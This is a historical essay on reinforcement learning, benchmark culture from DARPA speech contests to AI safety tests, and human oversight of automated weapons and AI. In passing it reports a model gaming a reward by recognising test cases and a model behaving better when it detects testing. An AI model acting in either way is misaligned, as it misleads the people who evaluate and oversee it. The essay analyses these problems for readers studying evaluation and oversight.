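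Suppose a system currently gives a situation a value of 5. It acts, receives a reward of 0, and finds itself in a situation to which it gives a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, that next situation is worth 9 from where the system stood a moment ago. The error is the difference between the new estimate and the old one:

error = reward + discount × next value − present value = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4

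The system moves only part of the way to the new estimate, since one experience may be misleading. The step size sets how far it moves. With a step size of 0.1, the value rises to 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. If the same thing happens again, the error is 3.6 and the value rises to 5.76, and with enough repetitions it approaches 9. The system learns even though the step brought no reward, because its own prediction improved along the way.

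The part of the error that combines the reward with the discounted next value also appears in the Bellman equation. Bellman's method works backward from the end of a problem and normally requires the probability of every outcome, while temporal-difference learning works forward from experience and doesn't need the probabilities. Barto was surprised by how close the two methods were. He was also surprised to find no sign that Samuel and Bellman, who had both used the basic operation in the 1950s, knew of each other's work. Samuel worked on games and Bellman on control, and the two fields had little contact. Chris Watkins brought the two lines of work fully together in 1989.

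Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s used the combination to approach the level of the best human players. Backgammon as he represented it has about 10²⁰ positions. By Barto's rough estimate, the standard form of dynamic programming would have needed more than 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the day to go through them once. Tesauro's program instead played more than a million games against itself and learned mostly about the positions that came up in play.

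Other evidence suggests that the Air Force project was not the only possible source. Ian Witten had published a form of the temporal-difference rule in 1977, building on work begun by the New Zealand researcher John Andreae, and Barto and Sutton did not discover his paper until 1981. Neuroscientists later found that the cells that release dopamine in animals' brains respond to unexpected rewards much as the error in Sutton's rule does. The researchers who devised the rule knew nothing about those cells, but they had borrowed from theories of animal learning, so some resemblance is natural. The resemblance would be hard to explain if the rule were an artifact of military planning.

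### In the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict text, a form of error correction in which the next word in the document is the right answer. Reinforcement learning comes afterward. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward is a score for the finished answer. In the method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, people compare answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. The usual algorithm of that period also trains a network to estimate the reward still to come, and uses temporal-difference errors to measure whether each step went better than expected.

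DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, without that network. For each mathematics or programming problem, the model wrote a group of answers and a program checked them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. By 2026 companies were also using reinforcement learning to train agents that write software or carry out long tasks on a computer, rewarding them when the result passed a test.

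The temporal-difference rule is thus optional in this kind of training. The Amherst project's remaining contribution is the distinction between a score and a correct answer, which Barto and Sutton recovered from Klopf's theory. A score is useful for tasks where nobody can write out the ideal response. But it also lets the model score well in ways nobody intended, such as by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and fails on everything else.

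### Wiener's predictor

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, described this danger long before anyone trained a language model. He volunteered for war research in September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain. An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner had to aim where the airplane would be by then. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use radar readings to predict a plane's position from statistics on its movements over the previous tens of seconds.

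The historian Peter Galison explained in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) that the statistics had to start over with every airplane, because one pilot's habits were a poor guide to another's. The predictor impressed officials who saw it, but it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was useless to a gunner.

Wiener could not question the pilot or look inside the cockpit, and for his purposes it did not matter whether the pilot or a gust of wind had moved the plane. He therefore treated pilot and airplane as a single machine that corrects its own course, and then treated the gunner on his own side the same way. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how this failed weapon project led Wiener to explain purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and an intended one. A thermostat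 does this when it turns on the heat in a cold room. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published the idea in 1943 and applied it to machines, animals and people. Wiener named the new field cybernetics in his 1948 book.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition was far too broad. He asked whether a clock that ran for years and broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that breakdown as its purpose. Wiener and a colleague conceded that even a crooked roulette wheel had a purpose in their sense, though they distinguished it from a guided missile, which corrects itself. Taylor's objection also points to a practical difficulty. An observer can work out from a machine's behavior where it is heading, but not whether its owner wanted it to go there.

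### The warning of 1960

Wiener took up that difficulty in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). By then, checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener thought a machine that learned could go beyond what its makers had put into it and might not remain under their control, particularly if it acted faster than people could follow, although many people still assumed this was impossible. He wrote that anyone using a machine they could not interrupt in time needed to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they truly wanted and not just "a colorful imitation of it."

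His military example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which have rules for deciding who wins. If those rules did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

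Wiener's next example was a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum production. The owner learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. An off switch would not have saved the business, because the owner did not know it was time to use it. Wiener compared this to a nervous disorder in which a patient's muscles work perfectly but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand.

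### Whether bad rewards are a military inheritance

The best argument for a military inheritance concerns how people state a goal. Thorndike did not have to define what his cats found satisfying, but Bellman's method, dynamic programming, requires an explicit criterion before it can begin. At RAND, the sponsor's needs suggested one, such as damage to the enemy or the military worth of a plan. By combining trial-and-error learning with dynamic programming, researchers produced a learner that would pursue any criterion a designer wrote down. Barto therefore treats the choice of reward as one of the designer's hardest tasks, and warns that a system can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to collect it.

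Bellman did not think that a method that worked for bombers would automatically work for a city. He observed that the mathematics of control assumed "that we know both the objective and the duration" of a process. When people asked why computers could not solve society's problems, he answered in part that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise."

But civilian projects also used explicit criteria. Massé's was to save coal, and an engineer who followed it without considering farmers downstream would have made the same kind of mistake as the owner of the bottle factory. Samuel's checkers program, which IBM built to play a parlor game, had a flawed criterion too. It measured its play by its advantage in pieces, which usually goes with winning. Wiener noticed that the checkers machines of the day finished off opponents clumsily because they played the same way throughout,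 although a nearly empty board calls for maneuver more than attack. In the story, King Midas made a similar mistake without a machine when he wished for a golden touch, which turned his food and his daughter to gold.

The military origin also did not keep people from noticing the failure. Wiener came to the subject through work on a weapon, published his warning in one of the most widely read scientific journals, and chose a war game as his first illustration. The problem is easier to take seriously when a badly chosen score could lead to nuclear war. If later researchers gave it less attention than it deserved, Barto's account suggests this was because most of reinforcement learning's successes came in games and simulations, where an absurd strategy does no harm and the programmer can start again.

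Errors in the rewards used to train language models have more direct causes than RAND's work. People who compare answers may prefer a confident one to a correct one, and a programmer can leave a case out of a test. These mistakes would be just as easy to make if Klopf had not worked for the Air Force.

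## Speech recognition contests and the single test score

In the late 1980s DARPA began using benchmarks to judge research on speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text. A benchmark combines a fixed task, a dataset and a score. The agency wanted proof that its money was buying progress in a field with a reputation for promising too much. Researchers now use benchmarks to judge most work in machine learning, including much of the work on AI safety.

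### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce did much to give speech recognition its bad reputation. A research executive at Bell Laboratories, he had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and in 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote to an acoustics journal that speech recognition attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" did. Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a leading speech researcher. Pierce objected to the field's methods as well as its promises. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment," writing that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it.

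Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, thinks Pierce's letter did even more damage than the translation report. Most American companies and universities left the field or limited themselves to small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one familiar speaker. But ARPA kept funding speech research for a while. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a history on a teaching site, the agency awarded contracts for a five-year speech program in 1971, and one of the resulting systems met the program's target in 1976. The long gap in government funding came after that, so the letter cannot fully explain it.

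IBM also continued its speech recognition research, for a commercial reason. Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972 and led its speech group, recalled that the company feared computers might one day be powerful enough for every customer, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing (Jelinek, 2009). His group compared programs on the same recordings, using a score that a computer calculated by a fixed rule. This answered Pierce because it made each new idea an experiment whose result other people could check.

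The idea was older than Jelinek's group. In 1959 Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs was collecting handwritten characters that other researchers later used to test their own recognition programs. The Saras Institute's outline of the history of speech technology also lists a 1980 NATO initiative that covered several languages. DARPA turned the existing practice of scored comparison into a regular contest between organizations, with a government laboratory as the scorer.

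### The common task method

Researchers call DARPA's procedure the common task method. It combines shared data, a hidden test set, one automatic score and a published comparison. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, from 1988) helped design the first tests and documented them.

For the shared data, the contractor BBN wrote sentences about managing naval resources, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud. The vocabulary had 991 entries, including "PACFLT" for the Pacific Fleet. About half of the recordings were for training. Because everyone used the same recordings, a better score was more likely to reflect a better program than better data, and a small laboratory did not have to pay for recordings of its own.

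The Bureau set the other half aside for testing and sent out its first selection in the last week of February 1987. The rules forbade contractors to tune their systems on it. The recordings were new to the systems, but Pallett (1987) acknowledged in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that both contractors already had the text of every sentence in the collection. In some cases they had fitted their grammars, the rules about which words could follow which, to a set that included the test sentences. Language models today can have a similar problem when test questions appear in their training text.

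A scoring program lines up a system's transcript with the correct one and counts the differences. In March 1987 each contractor still used its own scoring software, and systems didn't always write words the same way. BBN's system wrote San Diego as two words where the official vocabulary had one, and Carnegie Mellon's could produce "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus." Such differences could cause a correctly recognized word to be counted as an error. By October the Bureau had distributed a common scoring program and a standard spelling for every word.

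Contractors presented their results at DARPA's meetings, and the Bureau circulated its analysis. At first only people in the program saw this comparison, and public rankings came later. Participants also had to explain their methods, so a laboratory that did badly could copy a rival's best idea before the next test.

The early tests had a live component too. In March 1987 three visitors went to both BBN and Carnegie Mellon and read 30 sentences each into a microphone. The systems were so slow that they usually recognized only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the visitors read the rest for processing later. The live scores were comparable to those from the recordings, but the visits took considerable effort, and the organizers dropped them for June 1988. That was sensible, but it meant the official comparison no longer included anyone trying to use the systems. Contractors still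 had to report processing times separately.

### Sears, Wayne and the first contests

The best-known account of these contests is more dramatic than the records. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) draws on 45 interviews and on archives to trace how AI researchers came to judge their work by benchmarks. In its account, DARPA's Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech in 1985, proposed a competition in which the most accurate program would win the grant. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organized the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and which words best explain the audio. BBN's system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and won easily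 in 1988 after five more teams had joined.

Documents from the time differ on several points. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March workshop, names Commander Sears as the manager of the speech program and refers to a "dress rehearsal" that month. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, shows that the two systems were given different recorded tests. BBN's system had trained on the voices of its four test speakers. Carnegie Mellon's was tested on ten speakers it had not trained on, who read a different hundred sentences, and its results were reported about a month later. The same visitors tested both systems live, but BBN's system adapted to their voices beforehand. A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence about the relative merits of rules and statistics.

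The June 1988 comparison was fairer because the Bureau chose one set of 300 sentences for every kind of system. By then the two camps were less distinct, since in April Carnegie Mellon had reported results for Sphinx, a new system that also used hidden Markov models. There may also have been fewer participants than Koch and Peterson suggest, since Pallett (1989) lists only BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) in the early tests.

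Liberman credits Wayne with the method and dates his program to 1986. Kenneth Church, who helped bring statistics into language research in the 1980s, also credits Wayne. He writes in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that Wayne restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, and that no other sort of program could have got funding in America at the time. But Sears was in charge in March 1987, and Wayne seems to have joined DARPA only in 1988. Pallett also cites a Strategic Computing draft from December 1985 that already discussed how to test, which fits Koch and Peterson's date for Sears's proposal. Colleagues may remember Wayne as the program's founder because he went on to run and extend it for years.

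The accounts agree more about DARPA's motive. After two decades of AI grants with few conditions, the agency had to convince skeptics that speech research would not embarrass it again. In a 2011 talk summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman described the method's beginnings as "an attempt to ensure against fraud." A civilian agency with a doubtful program and a critic like Pierce would have wanted the same protection, so the concern was not specifically military.

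The military influence is easier to see in the choice of tasks. Wayne (1991), in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, attributed the investment to the Defense Department's need for the technology. The test sentences were about ships. When the method spread to translation, American government programs worked mainly on translating into English, because agencies wanted to know what foreigners were saying. A company selling software abroad had more reason to translate out of English.

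### Counting wrong words

The main score in speech recognition is the word error rate. The scoring program counts substitutions (S), where the system wrote a different word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. It divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker reads the sentence "The frigate is not ready for the exercise." At eight words, it is about the average length in the 1987 tests. Two systems each leave out one word.

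| Transcript | Missing word | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| frigate is not ready for the exercise | the | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| the frigate is ready for the exercise | not | 1/8 = 12.5% |

An officer could use the first transcript without noticing the mistake, but might send a broken ship to sea after reading the second. The Bureau also reported the share of sentences with no errors, but that figure wouldn't distinguish the two systems either, since both got the sentence wrong.

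The designers of the test knew that some mistakes were harmless, but a plain count of word errors avoided arguments about which ones mattered. Pallett noted in 1988 that a missing "the" accounted for a large proportion of the mistakes that good systems made and usually did not affect the meaning. The scoring program could identify sentences in which this was the only error, but only as a supplement to the official figures. It could also accept "max" as a synonym for "maximum," but the rules required contractors to leave that option off.

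The error counts were also less exact than they looked. A transcript with many errors can be lined up with the correct one in several ways, and the scoring program used the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated the effect. For a very poor system that actually left out 26.9 percent of the words, the program reported only 0.16 percent as left out, because it counted nearly all the missing words as substitutions. For a good system the differences were tiny. Because insertions count as errors, the total error rate can also exceed 100 percent, which surprises people who think of it as the share of words a system got wrong.

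Military sponsorship doesn't seem to explain why word error rate ignores meaning. According to KubeDojo, ARPA's 1971 program set its target in terms of meaning, allowing errors in fewer than 10 percent of cases. NIST's *Past Projects* describes yearly tests in GALE, a DARPA translation program of the 2000s, that counted the edits needed to make each translation fluent and accurate. The same sponsor therefore used measures of meaning before and after it adopted word error rate for speech. Counting words was attractive because a computer could do it cheaply, as often as a researcher liked, with no human judge. Speech researchers still use the measure long after DARPA's original contests ended, so the agency did influence how the field defines success.

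### Whether the score narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that judging work by accuracy alone eventually reduced AI research to a single approach, building ever larger neural networks. Besides the interviews, they analyzed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords related to five approaches and estimated how quickly papers on each were appearing. Papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, the year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. Papers on the other approaches kept appearing at roughly the same rate while the field grew, so their share fell.

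Their explanation is that if a paper needs a record score to get into a leading conference, the safest project for a researcher's career is to improve slightly on the current best system. Papers had often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which gave credit to a program that learned from little data. Tables that listed only final accuracy replaced many of these graphs, so a researcher whose method needed less data but was slightly less accurate had less to show.

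The test score is hard to blame by itself for the narrowing of the field, because benchmarks spread from the late 1980s and several families of methods competed on them for some twenty years, each in fashion at different times. Koch and Peterson recognize this and attribute much of the narrowing to graphics chips, very large datasets and the companies that could afford both. Their later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other, since large networks excelled at accuracy and were too opaque for reviewers to judge in other ways. Keyword counts can show that the field narrowed, but not how much each cause contributed or whether the narrowing was a mistake. Researchers might have abandoned the alternatives because those methods worked less well.

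Researchers who lived through the change disagree about it. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on language processing. Senior faculty remembered a small community funded by what one called "patient money" from DARPA, in which a good demonstration showed a machine doing something no machine had done before. One interviewee said this ended under Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001 and whose attitude was "show me the metrics."

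That claim rests on one person's memory, and DARPA had been running scored speech tests for 14 years when Tether arrived. Other interviewees named Wayne and Sears as the key figures instead. Both accounts could be right if Tether took a requirement that speech researchers already knew and extended it to the rest of language research. GALE's yearly tests date from Tether's time as director, but they do not show that Tether started the practice.

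Some of the interviewees blamed the demand for quick results for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Koch and Peterson blame benchmarks for the dominance of neural networks after 2012. The two complaints are compatible because a contest rewards whichever method is ahead at the time and gives little help to one that would need ten more years or a much faster computer. This held neural networks back until they took the lead, after which it helped them.

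Other interviewees welcomed the change. One thought that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas," and another was glad to see the end of techniques that people admired for their elegance but that performed poorly. The early speech contests are a good example. Language theorists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering," according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system. Their objection was reasonable, since the models contained almost no knowledge of grammar or of how people produce sounds. Years of argument had not settled whether a useful machine needed that knowledge. Repeated tests on the same recordings showed that a program could do better without most of it, at least for transcription.

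A score could also reveal progress too slow to notice in a demonstration. Some researchers complained at first that constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. But Liberman credits the method with making the field easier to enter and letting many small improvements accumulate over decades, until speech recognition became useful without any single breakthrough. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the ethical and political objections to benchmarks, but points out that they have undeniably driven progress and that scientists still lack a good account of why.

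The method has nevertheless begun to produce the kind of publicity it was meant to prevent. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *SOTA-Chasing*, warn that pursuing record scores could encourage claims of superhuman performance and unrealistic expectations, and then lead to another collapse in funding. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks AI developers highlight were created with little attention to whether they measure what they are supposed to. Their creators present results as progress toward general intelligence, although the questions mostly cover science and engineering, especially mathematics. Pierce's complaint about glamour would apply to such a leaderboard even if every score on it were correct.

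### Safety tests in the same format

Many of the safety tests that developers used in 2025 and 2026 would be familiar to Pallett. Testers write a fixed list of requests that a model should refuse, run the model on all of them, and have a program count the harmful answers. The program is often another language model, because no simple rule can recognize every harmful answer. AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons, has all four parts of the common task method: it gives developers practice prompts, keeps the official prompts hidden, scores the answers automatically, and publishes a grade for each system.

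Keeping the questions secret has become harder. A speech system of 1987 learned only from the recordings its makers gave it, whereas a language model trains on a large part of the Internet, where somebody may have posted the test. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes a supervised exam alongside the public benchmarks. The model would run in a sealed setting, and the organizers would keep replacing the questions and publish the details only after a delay. This would help keep the test hidden, but it would not change what a score can measure.

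Safety testing has a problem similar to the missing "not". Two models could each give harmful answers to 2 out of 100 requests, one by writing two cruel jokes and the other by giving two workable recipes for a poison. Both would have a harm rate of 2 percent. Testers can report jokes and poisons separately, and good ones do, but anyone who wants a single ranking must decide how many jokes are as bad as one recipe. That is a moral judgment, which a person has to make before the scoring program can apply it.

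Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on 1 percent of a certain kind of request, a test with 300 independent requests of that kind has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A perfect result is therefore compatible with 10,000 failures in a million such requests. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million requests, and these would have to resemble what real users ask.

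A fixed list of questions also cannot adapt to the model's answers. A person who wants a dangerous answer will rephrase the question after a refusal, so developers also use red teams, whose members have no answer key and can change their approach as they go. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct that error.

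A diffuse harm may not appear in any single answer. Suppose a chatbot reassures a lonely user in every reply, and after six months the user has stopped calling friends. A grader who reads the replies one by one might pass them all. Measuring this effect, like that of slanted news summaries, would take months, but a developer may have to decide next week whether to release the model.

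## Command and control and the human in the loop

Developers run tests like these before a system goes into use. Once it is in use, a common safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who watches the system and must approve its actions or can stop them. The armed forces had to plan for this role early because they connected computers to weapons in the 1950s.

### SAGE and its operators

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was an Air Force network for finding and intercepting Soviet bombers. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction center, where a computer combined them into a track of each aircraft's position and speed. The computer also worked out the orders to guide a fighter or missile to its target.

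*Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington for visitors to the direction centers, explains what the designers left to people. Operators identified aircraft and decided which weapons to commit. They could also recognize some patterns faster than the computers of the day. More than a hundred people worked in each center, most at consoles that showed only what their job required. The computer could force an urgent display onto an operator's screen, and a small second screen could show why the computer had rejected an operator's command. Operators therefore supervised the computer using information it had selected for them.

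Radar crews in the far north had the tedious job of watching screens that were usually empty, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded at the Air Force's request to develop air defenses. The laboratory's engineers built a radar that sounded an alarm when an aircraft appeared, so a small crew could run a station without watching the screens around the clock. The crew then depended on the alarm to detect anything important.

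The laboratory tested a prototype of SAGE with real aircraft around Cape Cod, beginning formal trials in October 1953. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, 62 interceptors flew against 50 attackers, and 24 of the interceptors succeeded. By 1957 the success rate was close to 100 percent, as long as the attack did not require more interceptions than the system could direct at once. Nobody learned how the operators would have performed in a war. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

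### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider had worked on the human side of SAGE before he joined ARPA. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) mentioned SAGE approvingly as a system that could suggest courses of action. But he was unimpressed by large control systems whose operators mainly did the jobs "that it proved infeasible to automate." He called such systems "semi-automatic," a word also in SAGE's name, and said they had been meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short.

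Licklider wanted a closer partnership, in which people would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results while the computer did the routine work. His main evidence came from his own work, not from air defense. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think. He once spent hours converting measurements from six speech experiments into a comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer.

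Licklider based his argument for speed on military needs. He thought a corporation president could usually wait for a briefing, but a commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision. Paul Edwards's claim that command and control lay behind Licklider's plans therefore fits the passages on displays and spoken commands well, but it fits the account of a scientist plotting graphs less well.

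Licklider also left very unlikely situations to people, because the combined probability of all such situations is "much too large to neglect." Suppose a system can go wrong in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day. The chance that at least one happens that day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The operator would face some rare emergency roughly every eleven days, usually a different one each time.

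Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people may supervise automated systems badly. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then expect those same operators to take over when conditions become abnormal. But operators who rarely control the process by hand get little practice for these situations. Bainbridge was writing about industrial process plants, so the problem is not limited to weapons.

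### Ten levels for an undersea arm

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer came from research on underwater vehicles. In the 1970s, deep diving was dangerous and expensive, and no robot could handle unfamiliar tasks on the seabed on its own. Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at MIT therefore studied supervisory control, in which a computer does short stretches of a job while a person monitors it and sometimes steps in. A report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center names the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's work and the Geological Survey, a civilian agency, as a partner in developing an undersea arm.

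Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
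| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
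| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it determines that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the person |

Sheridan's laboratory had a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt by following stored commands. It turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated the steps until the nut came free. At level 5, the computer would propose to start and then wait for approval, so nothing would happen if the operator had looked away. At level 6, it would announce its plan and go ahead unless the operator stopped it, so a distracted operator would consent without knowing it. At level 7, it would tell the operator only after removing the nut, too late for the operator to stop it from removing the wrong one.

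The operator of the MIT arm could interrupt it by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. But by then the stick and the arm might be in different positions, and the system had to realign them before the operator could steer.

The scale became widely cited among robot designers, but Shneiderman (2020) objects to its single line from human control to computer autonomy, because it suggests that adding one means giving up the other. A camera that focuses automatically still lets the photographer choose the picture and the moment. Shneiderman measures automation and human control separately and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The scale also leaves out how much time the person has and what the person can find out. Level 5 describes both a surgeon who can study a recommended operation for a day and a missile crew that has one minute to decide.

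### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first encountered it in the late 1970s, described its history for the think tank CNAS (2017). He counts it among the first American tactical weapons that could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. In its semi-automatic mode, a crew member must order each launch, which is close to level 5. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew intervenes, as at level 6.

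Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet with two men aboard was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly toward them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that a friendly plane should answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died.

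The British board found several contributory causes:

- **Classification.** The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the known threat from Iraq required.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
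- **Communications.** The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had little training in recognizing false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that its officials blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

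On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system classified the plane as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootings. It described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic," which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

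Those figures help explain why a generally reliable system could mislead its crew. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But American Patriot units engaged only eleven targets in the war, nine missiles and two friendly planes, so when they fired they were wrong almost one time in five. Friendly planes so outnumbered missiles that even very rare misclassifications accounted for a large share of the engagements.

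The board called for more operator involvement, along with new software, displays and training to make it possible. An Army briefing had already recommended manual operation and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units," according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing probably used "autonomous" as the British report did, to mean a battery working without its usual links to headquarters rather than a machine that acts alone. Manual control alone would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they would still have seen the same symbol, received no signal from the plane and had a poor radio link.

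### Trust and blame

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Much of the early research, in the 1990s, was on airline cockpits, so the idea also has civilian roots.

Discussions of military AI often cite the Tornado shooting as an example of automation bias, but it fits only partly. The crew accepted a false classification, as their training had encouraged them to do. But calling their trust "undue" implies that they ignored grounds for doubt, when they had few and only a minute to look for more. A warning about automation bias would have made them more hesitant, which might have saved the Tornado but could have got them killed if the missile had been real. A second source of information would have made it easier to tell whether they were facing a missile or an aircraft.

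In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Patriot crews could easily have become moral crumple zones, since a person had fired the missile at the Tornado. But the official findings mostly did not blame the crew. The British board blamed doctrine, equipment and planning, and Central Command accepted that the crew had acted within the rules. Elish's concern applies more to the proposed remedy of greater operator control. If that only means that somebody must confirm what the screen shows, that person will carry more responsibility without being any better able to catch a mistake.

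### Two rules for human oversight

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers human oversight.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Article 14 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | High-risk AI, such as software for hiring; the Act exempts purely military systems |
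| Main requirement | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | People can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use |
| Understanding | Training must cover what the system can and cannot do | Supervisors must be able to understand its abilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias |
| Stopping | Trained operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Supervisors must be able to intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure |
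| Extra check | Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use | Two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some police and border work |

Neither text requires a person to approve every action. The word "appropriate" allows a commander to authorize a mission in which the weapon later selects its own targets. The directive also exempts from senior review some supervised defensive weapons that protect bases or vehicles from attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption is understandable, because a crew under missile attack cannot study each target, but it reduces senior review of the weapons whose human supervisors have the least time.

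Article 14 covers more of the supervisor's job, and it names automation bias, which implies that having a human present may not be enough. Its weakness is that knowing about a bias does not give the supervisor the facts needed to correct it. A recruiter who knows that hiring software can be wrong may still have no practical way to tell which of 300 rankings is wrong.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

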